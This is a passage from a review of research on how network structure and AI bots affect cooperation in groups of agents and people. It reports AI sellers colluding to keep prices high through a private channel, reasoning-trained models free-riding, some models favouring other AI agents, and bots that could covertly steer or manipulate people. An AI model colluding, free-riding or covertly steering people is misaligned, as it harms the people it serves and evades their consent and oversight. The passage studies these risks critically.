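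Boundaries between communities protect cooperation when its benefit is small, but keep it from spreading when the benefit is large enough for it to survive without them. With help worth 2.5, the contact that could have made cooperation universal instead let free-riders take over. In the island model, the benefit needed for cooperation is nearly nine times as high when half of each agent's interaction is with other islands as when the links are very weak.

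The two approaches also rely on different mechanisms. Islands protect cooperators because agents copy their neighbours. In Gross and colleagues' model, agents can copy anyone, and cooperation survives because they reward one another for cooperating. We can therefore infer little about how often people need to meet outsiders from a result about how many bridges a network should have.

### Groups of AI agents joined by gateways

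None of these studies modelled AI agents, so the following is inference. Suppose two companies each run 50 agents, and each agent deals with all the others in its company. Everything between the companies passes through two gateway agents, one for each company. This resembles the chain of two brokers, which has a threshold of about 200. A single shared gateway would raise the threshold to about 1,000. Dividing the 100 agents into loosely connected teams of five would lower it to about 4.3, which would help cooperation far more than a better gateway would.

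That calculation applies only if agents copy the agents they work with. If each company gives all its agents the same prompt, each group changes its behaviour as a whole, and the number of links inside it hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues' results raise a different concern. Suppose the companies share a list of software faults that any agent can add to. Only the gateways deal with the other company, so outsiders would not reward the other agents for contributing. Those agents might cooperate well with their colleagues and still neglect the list. An operator could let ordinary agents deal directly with the other company, or have the gateways pass on records of who contributed. The records matter because participants in the experiment could reward universal cooperators only if they knew what those people had done.

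Opening the boundary is safer when exchanges are valuable. If they are worth little, opening it may leave the operator with less cooperation inside each company and none between companies.

A bridge can also help groups cooperate in ways that harm others. Nowak told the Harvard Gazette that connecting extremist groups with each other, while they remain cut off from wider society, could be dangerous. Among AI agents, a gateway between competing sellers could help them keep prices high, as the sellers in Anthropic's experiment did once they had a private channel.

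## AI agents placed among people

Many AI agents work among people and can influence how those people cooperate in several ways. As a partner, an agent can help the people it deals with or decline to. As an adviser, it can suggest whom they should link with. An agent that sits between two people can also connect them by passing things on or keep them apart by passing nothing on. For example, a single office assistant could answer colleagues' requests, suggest who should join a project and become the only contact between two teams.

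### A model of people and bots

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, calculated how many bots a network needs before cooperation does better than defection among the people in it. Their bots are partners and separators, but they don't give advice. The model works as follows:

1. Every node has k links. Each node is a bot with probability p and otherwise a person.
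2. People play the donation game with their human neighbours. Each person either cooperates with all of them or defects against all of them.
3. Bots follow a fixed rule. A neutral bot neither gives nor takes anything, so a link to it is worth nothing to anyone. A reciprocating bot rewards cooperation and withholds the reward from defectors, so a cooperator gains b − c from it and a defector gains nothing.
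4. From time to time, a person reconsiders and copies a human neighbour under the death-birth rule, with slightly better odds for neighbours who have earned more. Nobody copies a bot.
5. Very rarely, a person picks a strategy at random.

Random changes are so rare that the population spends nearly all its time either fully cooperating or fully defecting. Fu and colleagues measure the share of that time it spends cooperating, and count cooperation as favoured if the share is above 50%, which is what it would be if payoffs had no effect.

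### How many bots are enough

When a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacant place on a network without bots, the cooperator leads by b − ck. With four neighbours each (k = 4) and b = 3c, this is −c, so the defector is ahead. On a network with bots, each competitor has three neighbours besides the vacant place, and each of those is a bot with probability p.

A neutral bot in one of those positions saves the cooperator c, because the cooperator has nobody there to help. The cooperator's lead becomes −c + 3pc, which is positive once p exceeds one third. A reciprocating bot saves the cooperator c and also gives it b − c, so it adds 3c to the lead. The lead is then −c + 9pc, which is positive once bots make up more than one ninth of the nodes, or about 11%.

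Fu and colleagues derive the general thresholds for cases where b/c is below k:

- Neutral bots: p > (k − b/c)/(k − 1)
- Reciprocating bots: p > (kc/b − 1)/(k − 1)

| Links per node | b/c | Neutral bots needed | Reciprocating bots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 17% | 5% |
| 4 | 3 | 33% | 11% |
| 4 | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 3 | 78% | 26% |

The same mathematics shows that generosity alone doesn't help. A bot that cooperates with everyone gives b to cooperators and defectors alike, but only the cooperators give up c in return. The cooperator's lead stays at b − ck no matter how many of these bots there are. The same is true of bots that accept help and never return it.

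### Why too many bots stop helping

In their main simulation, Fu and colleagues used 800 nodes with four links each and b = 3.5c. Cooperation was highest when bots filled 40% to 50% of the nodes, and the best share was lower for reciprocating bots than for neutral ones. The table gives the cooperation levels their formula predicts for these settings. The simulations matched the formula well until bots outnumbered people, so the last two rows are less reliable.

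| Share of bots | Cooperation with neutral bots | Cooperation with reciprocating bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 42% |
| 20% | 51% | 69% |
| 40% | 55% | 78% |
| 60% | 55% | 73% |
| 80% | 53% | 61% |

Cooperation declines as bots fill more of the network because people have fewer human neighbours to copy. A person needs at least two human neighbours to compare payoffs and copy the better-paid one. With only one, payoffs no longer affect the choice. The share of people with at most one human neighbour rises from about 18% when bots fill 40% of the nodes to about 82% when they fill 80%. Fu and colleagues add that large numbers of bots break up clusters of cooperators and block the routes by which defectors could be converted.

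The human network can also fragment into small, disconnected groups when bots fill more than two thirds of the nodes. A person reached through one link has three other links, and above that threshold, fewer than one of the three leads to another person on average. In the formula, cooperation then moves back towards 50% because strategies spread by chance, so too many bots lose their effect but don't make defection more likely than cooperation.

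People can also earn less even when they cooperate more. Without bots, the average person in this example earns 4.2c per round. With 40% neutral bots, people cooperate more but have only 2.4 human neighbours on average, and they earn 3.3c. Reciprocating bots raise people's earnings to 7.8c because they provide benefits themselves. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) reports a similar conflict in simulations of bots that influence players from outside the game.

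The formulas apply only when every node has the same number of links. For networks where the number of links varies, Fu and colleagues simulated bots run by language models, which were generous, harsh or always cooperative. They again found a minimum share of bots and a best share, which both depended on how strictly the bots responded to defection. They placed the bots either at random or at hubs, but describe choosing positions as a difficult, unsolved problem.

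### Bots that rearrange links

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, tested bots as partners and as advisers. Their first experiment put 896 people in groups of 16, where each person started with about 4.4 neighbours on average. In each of 30 rounds, a player could spend 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents. After each round, players in 5% of all pairs could make or break a link, as in Rand and colleagues' 2011 experiment.

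In most conditions, each person also had one bot as a neighbour. Some bots just cooperated every round, while others played tit-for-tat, copying what their human neighbour did in the last round. Neither kind prevented cooperation from declining. The remaining bots always cooperated and offered their neighbour an extra chance to change a link, which the person could decline.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
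|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a random link | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to drop a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Groups whose bots helped them cut ties with defectors happened to start with the least cooperation but ended with the most. Over time, cooperators in these groups clustered together and earned more than defectors. Introducing people to cooperators had the opposite effect, because it gave defectors more people to exploit without making defectors any easier to leave.

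The failure of the tit-for-tat bots does not contradict Fu and colleagues' formula, because there were probably too few bots to test it. With b = 2c and about 5.4 neighbours per person, the formula requires reciprocating bots to make up 39% of each person's neighbours, but in the experiment they made up about 18%. This comparison is rough because the formula assumes a fixed network and people who copy success.

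A second experiment, with 128 people, used one bot per group of 16. This bot had five links and followed a more flexible rule. It left defectors and sought out cooperators. If a cooperating neighbour was linked to a defector, the bot suggested dropping the defector. If all of that neighbour's partners cooperated, the bot suggested adding another cooperator. Cooperation again improved substantially compared with groups without a bot.

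The single bot eventually spent more than half its time making introductions, although introductions alone had damaged cooperation in the first experiment. Introductions seem to be safe once the people involved have cut ties with defectors. The bot also moved to the edge of the network in later rounds, so cooperation may not have depended on it as a hub, but Shirado and Christakis didn't remove the bot to see whether cooperation would last without it.

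### A trained adviser

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a system they call a social planner to find its own way of recommending links. The planner did not play. It saw the whole network and everyone's last choice, then recommended links to make or break. Players could reject any recommendation.

McKee and colleagues trained the planner by trial and error for up to 50 million rounds. This would have taken far too long with real people, so they used simulated players fitted to the behaviour of real participants. They then tested the planner on groups of 16 people who played for 15 rounds, with the same costs and benefits as in the bot experiments. Across the four conditions, 69.5% of people cooperated at first.

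| Source of recommendations | People | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None, fixed links | 176 | 42.8% |
| Random | 208 | 57.0% |
| A rule that separates defectors from cooperators | 176 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 208 | 77.7% |

The planner almost always recommended links between two cooperators and recommended breaking every link between two defectors. Early in the game, it connected many defectors to cooperators, but later it more often recommended separating them. Cooperators ended up in a well-connected core, while defectors tended to be at the edge with a few partners, nearly all of them cooperators.

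To check that this strategy explained the results, McKee and colleagues wrote a simple rule to imitate it. The rule recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 further groups, it worked about as well as the trained planner. The networks were also unusually dense, so the researchers tested density separately. Cooperation fell when a planner created similarly dense networks regardless of what people had done, and it fell faster when a planner added as many links as it could.

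Shirado and Christakis's bots damaged cooperation by introducing people to cooperators, which seems to contradict this result. However, those bots only added links, while the planner also broke up pairs of defectors, kept defectors' neighbourhoods small and protected cooperators more as the game went on. Shirado and Christakis's analysis suggests why the planner's approach could work, since people were more likely to cooperate when they had fewer neighbours and when more of those neighbours cooperated. The planner created these conditions for defectors.

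The rule that separated defectors from cooperators slowed the decline of cooperation here but did not reverse it, a worse result than similar advice from bots produced in the 2020 study. The results are not directly comparable, because the games here were half as long and the bots in the 2020 study were also cooperative neighbours. Still, the benefit of cutting off defectors is less certain than it appears from the 2020 figures alone.

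### What people respond to

Fu and colleagues' thresholds depend on people copying neighbours who earn more, but such copying is hard to reconcile with the rise in cooperation in the planner's groups. The average defector in those groups never earned less than the average cooperator, so people who copied success would have turned to defection. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity probably played a part. This fits the experiments on fixed networks, where people responded more consistently to what their neighbours did than to what those neighbours earned.

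Fu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not change their behaviour as the model assumes. Neutral bots might still help if people cooperate more when they have fewer partners. Replacing a defecting neighbour with a bot that does nothing could then make people more cooperative, even if they never compare earnings. No experiment described here has tested this.

The model also describes the very long run. Each simulation ran for four billion steps, which gave each simulated person at least five million chances to reconsider. Payoffs only slightly influenced each choice. People in the experiments played only 15 or 30 rounds. The thresholds are useful for comparing kinds of bot, but they give an operator no reason to expect a visible effect within a month from a 12% share of reciprocating bots.

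### Bots whose behaviour or position changes

Unlike a scripted bot, which follows a fixed policy, an LLM agent can behave differently when its prompt, memory or underlying model changes. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that language models trained to reason at length became free-riders in public goods games, so an upgrade meant to make an agent more capable could also make it less cooperative.

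Suppose that b = 3c, every node has four links and 20% of nodes are reciprocating bots. A cooperator then earns 0.8c more than a competing defector. If an update turns all the bots into free-riders, the cooperator earns c less than the defector, and selection favours defection among the people even though they have not changed. Bots from different suppliers would be less likely to change together. A bot's behaviour may also depend on who its neighbour is, since some language models favour other AI agents when they are unsure whether a partner is human.

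In other cases, people choose the agent's policy themselves. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which participants could have an agent play for them in a game where the group faced a shared risk. Cooperation and group success increased when participants delegated, but the effect was weaker in groups that mixed people with agents.

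Random placement is another simplification. At the 11% threshold for reciprocating bots, it leaves about 62% of people with four neighbours without a bot as a neighbour. Shirado and Christakis avoided such gaps by giving each person exactly one bot neighbour. Real operators are more likely to put agents where there is the most work, often at hubs.

*Facilitating cooperation in human-agent hybrid populations through autonomous agents* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which agents at hubs had particular influence. A minority of agents could produce full cooperation in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, but adding more could disrupt it. *From LLM narratives to parameterized cooperation policies in multi-agent systems* reports that choosing whom to influence raised cooperation by about six percentage points in simulated networks of 80 to 640 agents. The gain was largest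 on networks grown by preferential attachment, where degrees are most unequal. The simulated agents responded predictably to influence, but real people may ignore or resist it.

Position and behaviour can also interact. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, an earlier study by Shirado and Christakis, people had to coordinate colour choices with their neighbours. The researchers varied the bots' positions in the network and how randomly they acted, and found that some randomness helped the group. People in that game shared a goal, so the result may not apply when people gain from defecting.

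### Partners that people know to be bots

People generally cooperate less with machines than with other people, a tendency researchers call the machine penalty. Recent experiments suggest that the penalty depends on how the bot behaves and whether people can see what it does. If the penalty applied to every bot, even one that reciprocated might fail because people exploited it or ignored its example.

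In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. Partners exchanged messages before choosing. Some students played with other people and some with GPT-4 agents, and in the main setting everyone knew which. Each agent was prompted to be cooperative (trying to help its partner), selfish (looking after itself) or fair (balancing both interests while slightly favouring its own).

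Students cooperated with fair agents about as often as with people. They cooperated significantly less with cooperative agents, even though those agents almost always cooperated, and less still with selfish ones. The results were much the same when students did not know whether their partner was a machine. Unconditional generosity also failed in the bot experiments and the mathematics above, but here it failed because people could take advantage of it.

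The students still broke promises to fair agents more often than promises to people. Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises themselves. This is only a correlation, so an operator would be unwise to design agents to break promises on that basis. Each pair in the experiment met only once, so it cannot show whether fair agents would raise cooperation among the people around them.

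The best recent evidence on groups comes from *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026). Three people and one scripted bot played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player had 100 tokens per round, and the four shared 1.5 times their total contributions equally. Some groups believed the fourth member was human, and others knew it was an AI.

Among the 236 participants, the label made no detectable difference, and the data ruled out an effect larger than five tokens. People responded mainly to how much the group had given in the previous round and to their own earlier contributions. The bot's behaviour also made little difference, whether it gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average. Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell who had given what. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label might matter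 more if people could see what the AI did, as they can see what their neighbours do in most of the network experiments.

People may resist AI agents less as advisers than as partners. When Shirado and Christakis repeated their most successful condition but told people which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them, the bots were just as effective.

### Who steers the group

If a few bots can change how a group behaves, whoever runs them can steer it towards or away from cooperation. In Fu and colleagues' model, bots can favour either behaviour. With b = 5c and four links per node, cooperation does better than defection when there are no bots. But if bots give b − c to defectors and nothing to cooperators, defection does better once bots fill more than 11% of the nodes. The experiments with people show a similar danger, as changing what the bots suggested was enough to lower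 the final level of cooperation from 79.4% to 31.7%.

Even steering towards cooperation raises the question of consent. The survey *Speaking of Opinions* treats such steering as a form of manipulation because it aims to get self-interested agents to adopt a strategy that someone else has judged best for society. The operator may also be wrong about what is best. Shirado and Christakis warn that the tightly knit groups their bots create could encourage groupthink and echo chambers.

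Shirado and Christakis stress that their approach needs no central authority. Each bot acts on local information, the bots "neither consolidate information nor enforce rules", and people decide for themselves whether to drop a partner. No controller has to watch the entire network, but someone still has to write the rule that every bot follows. In the main conditions, participants also did not know that bots were present.

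McKee and colleagues let participants reject any recommendation, and suggest that people should perhaps also be able to opt out of such a system altogether. They ask who should direct and fund these systems, and argue that affected communities must be able to shape, leave or resist them. But their planner saw the whole network, and a player who accepts one reasonable suggestion has not agreed to the structure that hundreds of suggestions produce. A right to refuse also protects people less if the system controls which alternatives they see.

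Fu and colleagues don't answer the objection directly. They present their bots as a means to the greater good and say it is crucial to align AI systems with human interests. Christakis also co-wrote a 2026 article on how malicious swarms of AI agents could threaten democracy, so the team is aware that such methods can be misused.

Operators could at least tell people about the bots. The link-breaking bots worked as well when people knew about them, so operators cannot justify hiding such bots by saying that disclosure would make them fail.
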